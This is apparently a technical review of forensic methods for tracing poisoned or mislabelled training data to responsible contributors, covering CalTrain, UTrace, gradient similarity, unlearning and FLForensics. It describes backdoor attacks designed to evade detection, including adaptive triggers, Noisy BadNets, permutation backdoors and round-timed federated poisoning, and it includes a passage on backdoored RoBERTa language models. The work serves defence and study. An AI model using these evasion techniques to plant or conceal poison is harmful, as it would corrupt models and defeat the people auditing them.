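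This may not matter to an investigator trying to catch an attacker, since a planted image is evidence whether or not it worked. It matters more for repairing the model, because a neighbour search could return nine planted images that had no effect on the model, and removing them would leave the backdoor in place.

### Poisoned images that blend in

Many defences against backdoors assume that poisoned and clean images of the same class form separate groups in the network's feature space, a property called latent separability. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two likely causes. The network may learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with its main task.

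Qi and colleagues designed attacks to prevent both. They put the trigger on a set of images but relabelled only some of them as the target class. The rest, called regularisation samples, kept their correct labels. Because some images with the trigger belong to other classes, the network has to use the image's real content as well as the trigger. This weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger on the inputs that the model should misclassify. Using a different partial trigger on each training image also scatters the poisoned images more widely.

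The attack has two versions. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, but splits the picture into 16 pieces and uses only a random half of them on each altered training image. Adaptive-Patch has four small patches, and puts one semi-transparent patch on each altered training image and two opaque ones on each test input. Both versions relabelled 150 images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set. Adaptive-Blend also added 150 correctly labelled images with the trigger, and Adaptive-Patch added 300.

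Adaptive-Blend worked on 76.5% of test inputs and Adaptive-Patch on 97.5%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Qi and colleagues then tried four defences that rely on latent separability. The table gives the percentage of relabelled images that each one caught, with BadNet, a standard patch attack, for comparison:

| Defence | BadNet | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
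| Activation clustering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

SPECTRE had caught at least 96% of the relabelled images in all six ordinary attacks they tried.

This stealth makes the attack less effective. Without regularisation samples, SPECTRE caught 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's relabelled images, but the attack worked on 89.0% of inputs. With 450 regularisation samples, SPECTRE caught none, but the attack's success rate fell to 56.5%. The attack becomes much easier to detect when it relabels as many as 1,000 images, because the network then learns the trigger strongly anyway.

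CalTrain's search may still work against these attacks because, unlike clustering, it starts from an input that carries the trigger. Suppose the clean images of a class lie at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, and two poisoned images lie at 6 and 7. A clustering method would put all seven in one group because no gap separates them. But a test image with the trigger, at 7.5, has the two poisoned images as its nearest neighbours.

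If the poisoned images were at 2.5 and 4.5 instead, the test image's nearest neighbour would be the clean image at 5, and the search would point to an innocent contributor. The full trigger in the test image makes this error more likely because it can push the test image away from training images that carried only a faint version.

Qi and colleagues didn't test a neighbour search, so it is unclear which account is more accurate. Their measurements are somewhat encouraging. When they trained a classifier on labelled poisoned and clean images to find the best boundary between them, the two groups still differed, though far less than in ordinary attacks. However, they examined the features just before the network's last layer, while CalTrain's fingerprints come from one step later and contain only ten numbers for CIFAR-10, which may remove some of the remaining difference.

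Even a successful search would miss much of the planted data. The regularisation samples carry the labels of other classes, so CalTrain excludes them before it measures any distances. They make up half of the planted images in Adaptive-Blend and two-thirds in Adaptive-Patch. An attacker who controlled two hospitals could supply these samples through one of them, and the search would never identify that hospital.

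### Detecting mislabelled data

Contributors' honest mistakes can do as much damage as attacks and are usually more common. Researchers have developed many ways to find wrong labels without waiting for a wrong prediction. Three of the main approaches use, respectively, an example's neighbours, predictions from models that were not trained on the example, and a record of how the model learned it.

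Neighbour disagreement is the method closest to CalTrain. It finds the training examples nearest to a given example, often ten, and flags that example if most of them have a different label. CalTrain could do this with its stored fingerprints if it searched all the classes instead of one.

Confident learning divides the training set into several parts and predicts the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so no model has had a chance to memorise the labels it checks. For each class k it then computes a threshold,

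tₖ = average of p̂ₖ over all examples labelled k

where p̂ₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Suppose scans labelled "tumour" get an average tumour probability of 0.7. If a scan labelled "clear" gets 0.9, it exceeds the threshold for the other class, and the method counts it as a probable tumour. These counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong in total.

Training-dynamics methods record the model's predictions after each epoch. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so they often give a wrong label a low probability for several epochs. Dataset cartography averages the probability of the given label over the epochs, while area under the margin averages the gap between the given label's score and the highest score among the other labels.

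For example, suppose a model sees a tumour scan mislabelled "clear" and a scan correctly labelled "clear". Over three epochs, it gives the mislabelled scan a probability of being clear of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the correctly labelled scan 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The final probabilities are close, but the averages are 0.40 and 0.88, and only the mislabelled scan's average is below one half.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many combinations of these ideas on image and tabular data. No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the probabilities over all epochs, as in the example, then measured the margin between the given label and the most probable other label. They also found that most methods other than confident learning did better with predictions from a model that had trained on the examples being checked. CalTrain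 already produces these predictions during training. Storing one probability per epoch would take 48 bytes per example for a 12-epoch run, far less than a VGG-Face fingerprint.

Neighbour disagreement does badly in recent tests on finished models. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different scores separate wrong labels from right ones, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across 11 sets of labels, a vote among the ten nearest neighbours averaged 0.77. Confident learning averaged 0.97, but it needed four additional training runs, which took about 23 minutes.

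The neighbour vote fails because the network has memorised the wrong labels. When the network learns to classify a mislabelled cat as a dog, it moves the cat's features towards those of dogs. The cat's nearest neighbours are then correctly labelled dogs, so their vote agrees with the wrong label. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 39.4% were wrong. The neighbour vote flagged 45.0% of the examples after two epochs, which is fairly close, but only 9.0% after 40 epochs, by which time the model had memorised 99% of the wrong labels.

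Memorising labels is a problem for CalTrain because it computes its fingerprints after training, from the end of the network, where memorising changes the features most. Li, Fan and colleagues tested a score computed only from the final features and output probabilities, which are close to what CalTrain stores. Its AUC was 0.96 after two epochs and 0.65 after 40. CalTrain's models, trained for 12 epochs, may memorise fewer labels, but contributors would do better to compute a second set of fingerprints early in training. They could also use a score based on gradients from earlier layers, whose AUC was still 0.96 on the finished models.

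Memorising mislabelled examples doesn't necessarily harm CalTrain's search for the causes of an error. CalTrain searches only within the predicted class, and a mislabelled example that has moved towards that class can still be close to a misclassified input, as the women in Buckley's class were to Eleanor Tomlinson. But because of memorising, investigators can't tell from the fingerprints which neighbours have wrong labels, so they have to look at the originals.

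The neighbour vote may also be weaker than confident learning for reasons unrelated to memorising. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) compared confident learning with SimiFeat, a more elaborate neighbour method, using the same features for both. Confident learning consistently did as well or better.

Most of these tests used labels that researchers had changed at random or collected from hurried annotators. Confident learning did much worse, with an AUC of 0.69, when Li, Fan and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to similar classes, such as from one kind of tree to another.

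Confident learning also struggles with errors in a real archive. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a review of 40,000 test pages from a collection of scanned documents found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of 11 models supplied the predictions, and its default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, but about half or more of the flagged pages had correct labels. A hospital's errors are probably more like these than like random ones, because clerks and radiologists tend to confuse things that look alike.

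Unusual examples also cause false alarms. *LEMoN* (2024) explains that dataset cartography is based on the assumption that wrongly labelled examples are hard to learn. Scans of rare tumours are hard to learn even when they are labelled correctly, so a hospital that specialises in rare cancers might have more of its scans flagged than a hospital that labels common cases carelessly.

### Telling mistakes from malice

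None of these methods can determine whether someone planted a wrong label on purpose, because they calculate a score from the example, its label and the model's behaviour. If a clerk mistakenly labels a tumour scan "clear" and an attacker deliberately gives the same scan the same label, the model receives the same data and the score is identical. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CalTrain doesn't distinguish between the ways bad data gets into training.

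Even a pattern across many examples may not show whether the errors were deliberate. An attacker usually wants errors in one direction, such as tumours labelled "clear", but honest errors can be just as one-sided. The roughly 240 wrong pictures in Buckley's class all carry the same name, which a faulty script could have caused. A hospital might also label every benign tumour "clear" because its doctors use the word differently.

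Attackers can also imitate honest mistakes. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 35% of the wrong labels in a set of human labels for CIFAR-100 named a class closely related to the right one. Their gradient-based method caught 28% of these errors, compared with 54% of the less plausible errors. An attacker who mislabels scans only with conditions that doctors often confuse with the correct diagnosis is therefore harder to catch, and can more plausibly claim to have made a mistake.

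Some malicious examples are correctly labelled, so even a perfect detector of label errors would miss them. The altered cat images in a feature-collision attack do show cats, and Qi and colleagues' regularisation samples are labelled correctly by design.

The original images can help show whether mislabelling was deliberate, which the scores can't. If a hospital submits 40 tumour scans labelled "clear" and every one has the same white square in the same corner, careless labelling is an unlikely explanation. The square could still have come from a scanner, or from an intruder who used the hospital's key, so the name in the linkage record is only a starting point for investigating the people involved.

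## Measuring responsibility with gradients and unlearning

CalTrain's search ranks training examples by how close they are to a misclassified input, but a close example may have had no effect on the model's answer. Two other approaches try to measure whether training examples caused the error. Unlearning removes the influence of some of the data from the model and checks whether the error goes away. Gradient methods use saved checkpoints from the training run to measure how strongly each example pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

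### Taking data out of the model

In principle, an investigator could retrain the model without one suspect scan and see whether the mistake remains. This requires a full training run for every scan and would rarely reveal anything, because a model that learned a backdoor from 500 poisoned scans will learn it just as well from 499. Removing groups of scans together avoids this problem, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

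Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, looked for a cheaper test. They first tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing one example without retraining:

I(z, ẑ) ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(ẑ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is a training example, ẑ is the misclassified input paired with the model's wrong answer, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on each, n is the number of training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the calculation's precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that it flagged) were both below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

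Their own method, also called Poison Forensics, works on clusters:

1. Group the training examples by how they change the model's weights.
2. Unlearn one cluster approximately, with a short burst of further training that undoes what the model learned from it.
3. If the model's answer to the misclassified input hardly changes, treat the cluster as innocent and discard it.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until there is nothing left to discard.

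Shan and colleagues tested this on six attacks, three of them clean-label, against image and malware classifiers, and report over 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. The method identifies examples rather than contributors, so investigators also need a log of where each example came from, such as CalTrain's linkage record. They also need the training data itself, which a hospital may have deleted before the investigation.

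*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, 2022) presents Camel as a way to trace a fault to the responsible party while keeping the data private. Camel tests contributors rather than individual examples, so it prepares a copy of the model for each contributor with that contributor's whole dataset unlearned. When somebody reports an error, the system runs the input through every copy. If the error disappears only in the copy without hospital B's data, that data caused it.

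### Two contributors with the same poison

Suppose hospitals B and C collude, and each supplies the same 200 tumour scans with a white square and the label "clear". If an investigator retrains the model without hospital B's data, the new model learns the backdoor from hospital C's copies and still misclassifies the reported scan, so hospital B seems innocent. The scan is also misclassified if the investigator leaves out only hospital C or only the honest hospital A. The backdoor disappears only if the investigator removes both B's and C's data.

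Rose and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let L_c(θ) be the model's average error on clean data, L_p(θ) its average error on poisoned data, and α the clean share of the training set. Training then minimises

α L_c(θ) + (1 − α) L_p(θ)

If some model minimizes both errors at once, it also minimizes their total for every α between 0 and 1. Removing one copy of the poison then changes α but not which models are best. Such a model usually exists for backdoors, because clean images don't carry the trigger and a large network can learn both behaviours without conflict.

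Real training doesn't reach the exact minimum, so removing part of the poison could still weaken a backdoor, but often not enough. Li and colleagues, who designed Δ-Influence, cite an experiment in which a simple patch backdoor remained after retraining without a random half of the poisoned images. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) removed different shares of the poison, from a single image to all of it, and retrained. On average, retraining restored the correct answer for only 40.68% of poisoned inputs, even counting the runs with all the poison removed. Their own method instead shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poisoned images than to the rest of the data. It restored 93.72%, because without retraining the model couldn't relearn the backdoor from the undiscovered poison.

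Camel's approximate unlearning has a similar advantage over retraining. In Rose and colleagues' analysis, it trains the model to give every class equal probability on the contributor's examples. Doing this to hospital B's scans damages the model's response to the white square, which hospital C's scans also rely on. For a trigger that never appears in clean data, the probability p of the attacker's chosen class changes to

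p′ = p + r(1/K − p)

where K is the number of classes and r is the share of the poison that this contributor supplied. Take ten classes and a model that is certain of the wrong answer, so p = 1. Unlearning the only malicious contributor lowers p to 0.1. Unlearning one of four equal partners lowers it only to 0.775, so the wrong answer stays, but the drop still sets that contributor apart from an honest one, whose removal leaves p at 1.

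An investigator could also retrain the model once for each possible group of contributors, leaving that group out, and look for the smallest group whose removal fixes the error. With ten contributors and up to four of them malicious, that means 385 training runs. Duplicated data is less of a problem for Poison Forensics because the method doesn't use data ownership. Identical scans change the weights identically, so copies from hospitals B and C should end up in the same cluster.

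### Comparing gradients

Each training step moves the model's weights in a direction that reduces its error on the current examples. If that step also makes the model more confident that a reported tumour scan is "clear", those examples helped cause the mistake. An investigator can measure this by computing one gradient for the training example and another for the reported scan paired with its wrong label, then checking whether they point the same way.

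An earlier method, TracIn, multiplies the two gradients together at several saved checkpoints (copies of the model from different stages of training) and adds up the results. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that this favours examples the model gets badly wrong, because they have large gradients. An example the model has already learned has a small gradient and so a low score, even if it caused the mistake. To demonstrate this, they trained a network to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. When the network classified a new zero as an aeroplane, the 150 zeros were the obvious cause, but existing methods consistently failed to rank them highly. Correcting for the size of the gradients improved a standard measure of the ranking by up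 to 25 times.

Their corrected score, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), is

GAS(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ · [gₜ(z) · gₜ(ẑ)] / (‖gₜ(z)‖ ‖gₜ(ẑ)‖)

where gₜ is the gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate at that point. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Take a model with two weights, one checkpoint and a learning rate of 1. The reported scan has the gradient (3, 4). One training scan is a poisoned scan that the model has almost finished learning, and the other is a blurred but honest scan that it still gets badly wrong:

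| Training scan | Gradient | Plain product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, from hospital B | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Blurred, from hospital A | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 |

The plain product puts hospital A's scan far ahead, while the cosine puts hospital B's first.

The calculation for hospital B's scan uses only that scan, the reported scan and the saved weights. If hospital C supplied a copy, the copy would also score 1.0, and hospital B's score would stay the same. Both hospitals would therefore stand out, which retraining couldn't achieve. Duplication can still affect the scores indirectly, because the saved weights depend on the whole training set. With more copies, the model might learn the backdoor before the first checkpoint.

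Hammoudeh and Lowd report that GAS often found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. They also use the scores to recognise attacks, because an input that an attacker has targeted tends to have unusually many very influential training examples, while an ordinary input has mostly weak influences. This could help investigators decide whether a wrong prediction is worth tracing, which a nearest-neighbour search can't do.

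### UTrace's score for each contributor

Rose and colleagues built UTrace to turn these scores into one responsibility score per contributor. Averaging the scores of all a contributor's examples doesn't work well if only a few are poisoned. Suppose hospital B supplies 1,000 scans. Two are poisoned and score 0.9, and the other 998 average 0.05, so B's average is 0.052. Hospital A is honest but has more scans that resemble the reported one, so its average is 0.06 and it appears more responsible than B.

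UTrace instead averages only the k highest scores from each contributor:

sᵢ = (1/k) × (sum of contributor i's k highest GAS scores)

With k = 2, hospital B scores 0.9. If hospital A's two highest scores are 0.4 and 0.3, it scores 0.35.

Rose and colleagues mostly used k = 32, but the best value depends on the attack. For a standard patch backdoor with four malicious contributors, raising k from 32 to 64 reduced the share of those contributors they found from nearly all to under 40%. They attribute such drops to innocent examples diluting the score, but that can't fully explain this one, because each malicious contributor held about 625 poisoned images, more than enough to fill the top 64. For a different attack, k = 256 worked best. An investigator who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose k.

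#### Gradient sketches

The image classifier in these tests, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. Storing a full gradient for each of 50,000 images at 50 checkpoints would take about 110 terabytes. UTrace therefore keeps only the gradient of the network's last layer and compresses it into a sketch of 64 numbers. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix G with 64 rows of random values, drawn so that, on average,

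(Gu) · (Gv) = u · v

for any two gradients u and v. The sketches can then replace the gradients in the GAS formula. For two unrelated gradients, 64 numbers typically give a cosine that is off by about 0.125. UTrace draws a new matrix at every checkpoint so that one unlucky draw doesn't spoil the whole score. If all 50 checkpoints counted equally, the typical error would shrink to about 0.02.

Using only the last layer makes UTrace more like CalTrain than its formula suggests. In the last layer, each gradient is the product of two things: the features h that enter the layer, and the error e, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Apart from a small correction for the layer's constant terms, this means that

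cos(g, ĝ) = cos(e, ê) × cos(h, ĥ)

where the hats mark the values for the reported input. In a model with only "tumour" and "clear", the first factor is +1 if the training label matches the wrong prediction and −1 if it doesn't. The rest of the score is just the similarity of the features.

UTrace still has two advantages over a search through fingerprints. It compares the 512 features that enter the last layer instead of the few class scores that leave it, and it does so throughout training, including the early epochs, before the network has memorised wrong labels. But like CalTrain, it misses responsible examples in other classes. For instance, the tumour scans with the bright line from hospital C's machine can't get positive scores for a missed tumour, even if they caused the error.

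### Tests with ten contributors

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with the kind of approximate unlearning that Camel uses. They divided CIFAR-10 almost evenly among ten simulated contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. They set each method's threshold on clean models so that it would accuse only 0.1% of honest contributors.

The tests covered four standard attacks. BadNets is the patch backdoor, and the subpopulation attack mislabels a group of similar images. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent are clean-label attacks that alter 1% of the images. Witches' Brew targets a single test image, while Sleeper Agent uses similar methods to plant a backdoor. The table gives the percentage of malicious contributors that each method found:

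| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Subpopulation | 92.1 | 1.6 | 72.2 | 24.0 |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Sleeper Agent | 79.4 | 9.4 | 35.3 | 0.2 |

Unlearning seems to perform best on BadNets, but it wrongly accused up to 2.5% of honest contributors, far above the intended 0.1%. At the 2.5% rate, with nine honest contributors, roughly one in every four or five investigations would produce a false accusation. UTrace wrongly accused at most 0.02% of honest contributors.

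Both methods were much better at ranking contributors than at flagging the malicious ones. Under Witches' Brew, the contributor that UTrace ranked first was malicious in every trial, even though none of the four malicious contributors scored above the threshold. An investigator could use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute.

Correct labels alone don't explain why the clean-label attacks were hard to trace. Rose and colleagues also tested two backdoors in a malware classifier. One changed the labels and used a trigger made of randomly chosen features, and UTrace found only 1.6% of the malicious contributors when there were four. The other was a clean-label attack whose trigger used features the classifier already relied on, and UTrace found 98.4%. The researchers suggest that a backdoor is more visible in the gradients when its trigger uses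 important features.

The number of contributors also affects detection. When eight of 20 contributors were malicious, UTrace found 43.2% of the malicious ones under BadNets, though it still made few false accusations. Under the subpopulation attack, it found 60.2%, while unlearning found none.

Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing clean-label attacks may need several reported errors. Δ-Influence, by Li and colleagues, gets more evidence from a single error. It computes the influence of every training image on the misclassified one, then blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, gives it a random label, and computes the influences again. The influence of poisoned images almost always falls, because the change breaks their link to the target, while the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. The method flags a training image if its influence falls sharply under nearly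 all of the changes. This is the gradient-based method that stopped Witches' Brew in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, 2026) proposes tracing poisoned images by clustering their features, which is closer to CalTrain's approach than to the methods in this section.

#### Language models

UTrace also worked on RoBERTa, a language model that Rose and colleagues fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tried four kinds of trigger: a pair of stray letters, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and a biblical writing style. When four contributors were malicious, UTrace found between 34% and 85% of them, depending on the trigger, while unlearning found at most 5%.

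A model that writes text would be harder to handle. Its output has no single wrong label, so the investigator would have to compute the gradient for a whole harmful passage. The last layer is also very large. With 100,000 possible tokens and 4,000 features, its gradient has 400 million numbers, and a random matrix that reduces them to 64 has 25.6 billion entries, more than the number of parameters in many complete models. Designers would need a more compact way to generate the sketches.

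### Unbalanced data

Rose and colleagues gave each contributor almost the same mix of classes, so their tests don't show whether UTrace would falsely accuse a hospital that supplies most of the "clear" scans. Jia and colleagues avoid such accusations in federated learning with the second score described earlier. Their system, FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, scores each contributor i by

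sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(ẑ; wₜ) · uₜ,ᵢ

where wₜ is the shared model in stored round t, uₜ,ᵢ is the update that the contributor sent, and αₜ is the learning rate. The score is positive if the updates made the model more confident in its wrong answer. The second score comes from the same calculation for an unrelated input, which can simply be random noise. The system groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and accuses the groups whose second score is low relative to the first.

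Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified at least 95% of contributors correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. In a test of the feature-collision attack, it found every malicious contributor but also flagged five of the 80 honest ones. It doesn't work on attacks that only lower the model's overall accuracy, because a misclassified input then looks no different from the unrelated input.

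Jia and colleagues also applied the idea to single images in central training. On their unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a detector based on GAS flagged 19.1% of the clean images, about as many as Poison Forensics. With the second score added, the detector flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones. With a real image in place of random noise, it flagged 0.2% and missed none. UTrace could use the same correction with little extra computation, because it would only need to compare the stored sketches with one more input.

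### Storage and computing time

The table compares what each method stores for CIFAR-10 and how much computation it adds to training. Apart from the figure for FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues report, the sizes are estimates based on the published settings and 4 bytes per number:

| Method | Stored data | Size | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTrain | One fingerprint per image | 2 MB | One forward pass over the data |
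| Camel | Ten altered models | 0.4 GB | About 50 epochs of further training |
| UTrace | 50 sketches per image and 50 checkpoints | 2.9 GB | 50 forward passes over the data |
| FLForensics | Updates from 100 contributors in 150 rounds | 15.2 GB | Almost none |

CalTrain's storage advantage depends on the number of classes. A VGG-Face fingerprint takes up 10.5 kB, while 50 sketches take up 12.8 kB for any model. The 50 VGG-Face checkpoints would take up more space, at about 27 GB.

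All of these amounts are manageable. UTrace's main overhead comes from multi-party computation. For CIFAR-10, computing the sketches took 374 hours, or more than two weeks, with servers on a fast local network and a protocol that assumes they follow the rules. A protocol that tolerates cheating servers took 1,372 hours. Camel needed about twice as long in both cases.

Tracing one error then took UTrace 44 to 48 seconds with the faster protocol and about three and a half minutes at most with the stronger one. Servers in different cities would be much slower, because multi-party computation requires constant communication between them. With a simulated delay of 80 milliseconds per round trip, the faster protocol took about an hour and three-quarters, and the stronger one took just over six hours. Camel is faster at this stage, taking 27 seconds with the stronger protocol on a local network,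 because it runs only ten models instead of 50.

### Gradient scores inside an enclave

An enclave could compute the same scores with ordinary arithmetic. Rose and colleagues measured UTrace's accuracy on normal GPUs, separately from its overhead under multi-party computation, so an enclave running the same code should identify contributors equally well. CalTrain's enclave computes only fingerprints, so the overhead of adding gradient scores has to be estimated.

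UTrace's 30 training epochs take about as much arithmetic as 90 forward passes over the data, so the 50 more passes needed to make the sketches would add 56%. An enclave could avoid most of this extra work by making the sketches during training, when it has to compute each example's features and error anyway. But the weights change throughout an epoch, so a sketch would no longer match its checkpoint exactly. Tracing an error would take 50 forward passes for one image and about 160 million multiplications to compare it with every sketch, which an ordinary processor could do in less than a second.

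CalTrain splits the network and runs its last layer on the operator's side, where the operator could read or falsify the gradients, so the whole network would have to run inside a confidential virtual machine and GPU. Contributors would then rely on the hardware rather than on enough of the servers being honest, as in multi-party computation. The enclave would also have to hide which examples score highest. It could sort them with a data-oblivious algorithm, as UTrace already does between its servers.

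The stored data would need at least as much protection as CalTrain's fingerprints. The sketches come from richer features and contain 3,200 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with ten in a fingerprint. However, fewer people would have a reason to see anything derived from the sketches. UTrace releases only a score for each contributor, because scores for individual examples could reveal who was in the training set. An investigator would also have to submit the image itself, since only the enclave holds the checkpoints. This would prevent people from probing the database with made-up fingerprints, which is possible in CalTrain.

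An enclave could also prove that a model was repaired. After an error is traced to hospital B, the other hospitals may want evidence that the operator retrained the model without hospital B's scans. Inspecting the new model can't provide it, because a model's weights don't reveal whether someone's data has been removed, according to *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025). An attested enclave could retrain the model and sign a list of the hashes of every example it used.

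### Attacks on the scores

A malicious contributor who knows how investigators measure responsibility can design poison to mislead them. Rose and colleagues built two such attacks against unlearning.

The first, Noisy BadNets, gives many of the triggered images random labels. The model then assigns similar probabilities to every class for any image with the trigger, with the attacker's class slightly ahead. Suppose the attacker's class gets 15% and each of the other nine gets about 9%. The attack still works, but unlearning the only malicious contributor's data lowers the probability of the attacker's class from 15% to 10%, a drop that is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between contributors.

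The second is a permutation backdoor, which maps each class to a different wrong class. For example, the model might label a cat image containing the trigger as a dog, and a dog image containing it as a ship. The model has to recognise the cat before it can give the wrong label the attacker intended. Unlearning an honest contributor's data makes the model worse at recognising cats, which also disrupts the backdoor and makes that contributor appear responsible for it.

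These are the percentages of malicious contributors found with the same thresholds as before:

| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy BadNets | 22.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 95.3 |
| Permutation backdoor | 78.9 | 18.7 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| Both combined | 0.6 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 90.0 |

Unlearning also ranked contributors badly. Mean average precision is 1 when every malicious contributor ranks above every honest one. With two malicious contributors, the Noisy BadNets attack reduced unlearning's score to 0.48, while UTrace's stayed above 0.99.

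This comparison favours UTrace, since both attacks target its competitor. Hammoudeh and Lowd did test GAS against poison optimised to evade it, and report that their method remained effective. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge a possible weakness in UTrace, which assumes that poisoned examples push the model in the same direction as the reported input. An attacker might instead change how the early layers represent images, so that the wrong answer follows indirectly. Rose and colleagues don't know whether such an attack is possible. UTrace's CIFAR-10 sketches would probably be poorly suited to detecting it, because they cover only the last layer.

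Attackers can also exploit the timing of the checkpoints, because a contributor in federated learning chooses what to send in every round. Jia and colleagues tested contributors that attacked in each round with 20% probability. FLForensics missed 35% of them, and the backdoor worked on 20% of inputs. Jia and colleagues conclude that evading detection makes an attack less effective, but a 20% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try five times. They stored every tenth round and didn't test contributors that behave honestly only in the stored rounds. A server could prevent this by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret. CalTrain's contributors can't time an attack this way, because they submit all their data before training and the enclave shuffles it.

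The person who reports the error could be dishonest too. Somebody who wants to incriminate hospital A could take a scan similar to hospital A's, alter it slightly until the model misclassifies it, and submit it as evidence of poisoning. Hospital A's examples might then get the highest scores even though nobody poisoned anything. UTrace assumes the people who report errors are honest. Rose and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments to guard against false reports. These commitments could prove that the model received the scan and gave that answer, but they wouldn't show whether somebody had altered the scan beforehand.

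## From suspicious examples to responsible contributors

CalTrain's fifth claim is that the source named in a linkage record is the party to hold responsible. If the record names hospital B as the source of a suspicious scan, investigators still have to show that the scan caused the error and that hospital B was at fault, because the record covers only where the scan came from. If hospital B disputes this, they also have to prove it to an outsider, such as a court.

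### Origin, cause and fault

Take the earlier example of 40 tumour scans labelled "clear", each with the same white square, and suppose they arrived under hospital B's key. There are at least four possible explanations:

| What happened | Who is at fault | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital B planted the scans | Hospital B, or one of its employees | Records of who edited the images and labels |
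| A scanner printed the squares and a clerk entered the wrong labels | Hospital B, for carelessness | The same square on scans that hospital B never submitted |
| An intruder used hospital B's key | The intruder, and hospital B if its security was poor | Login records, and archived originals without the squares |
| Hospital B passed on a poisoned public dataset | Whoever altered the dataset, and hospital B if it skipped normal checks | The downloaded file, and an earlier version without the squares |

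The linkage record names hospital B in every case, and the fingerprints and gradient scores are also the same.

Public data could realistically be poisoned. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a dataset from an open platform, alters it to support a false conclusion, and uploads it again. Honest scientists' AI agents then find and use the altered copy. A hospital that adds public scans to its own could make the same mistake. CalTrain records only one source per example, so it would identify the hospital but not the platform or the attacker. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that tracks which parts of the original sources each training record derives from. With such a record, the hospital could show where it got the scans.

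The error may also come from how the operator trained the model. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of a whole training stage by asking how the model would have behaved without that stage's updates. For example, if a model gives a tumour scan a 90% chance of being "clear", and would have given it 20% without fine-tuning, the effect of fine-tuning is 70 percentage points. The estimate measures causal effect, but doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

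Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal way to separate the two in 2004. They define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. If hospital B alone supplied the poison, k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. If hospitals B and C each supplied enough to plant the backdoor, removing hospital B's scans makes no difference until somebody also removes hospital C's. Then k is 1, and each hospital's responsibility is 1/2.

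In their definition, blame also depends on what the party believed at the time. If hospital B thought a public dataset had a 1% chance of being poisoned, its blame for passing it on is 0.01, even though its responsibility is 1. A careless hospital may never have considered the risk, so investigators could instead use the probability it would have reached after normal checks. Either way, they need to know what people at the hospital knew, which training records don't contain.

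### Handing over the originals

In CalTrain's last step, investigators ask the named contributors for the original files and check them against the stored hashes. A radiologist can see that a label is wrong or that 40 scans have the same square only after this step. Gu and colleagues assume that contributors have agreed beforehand to cooperate and don't say what happens if one refuses.

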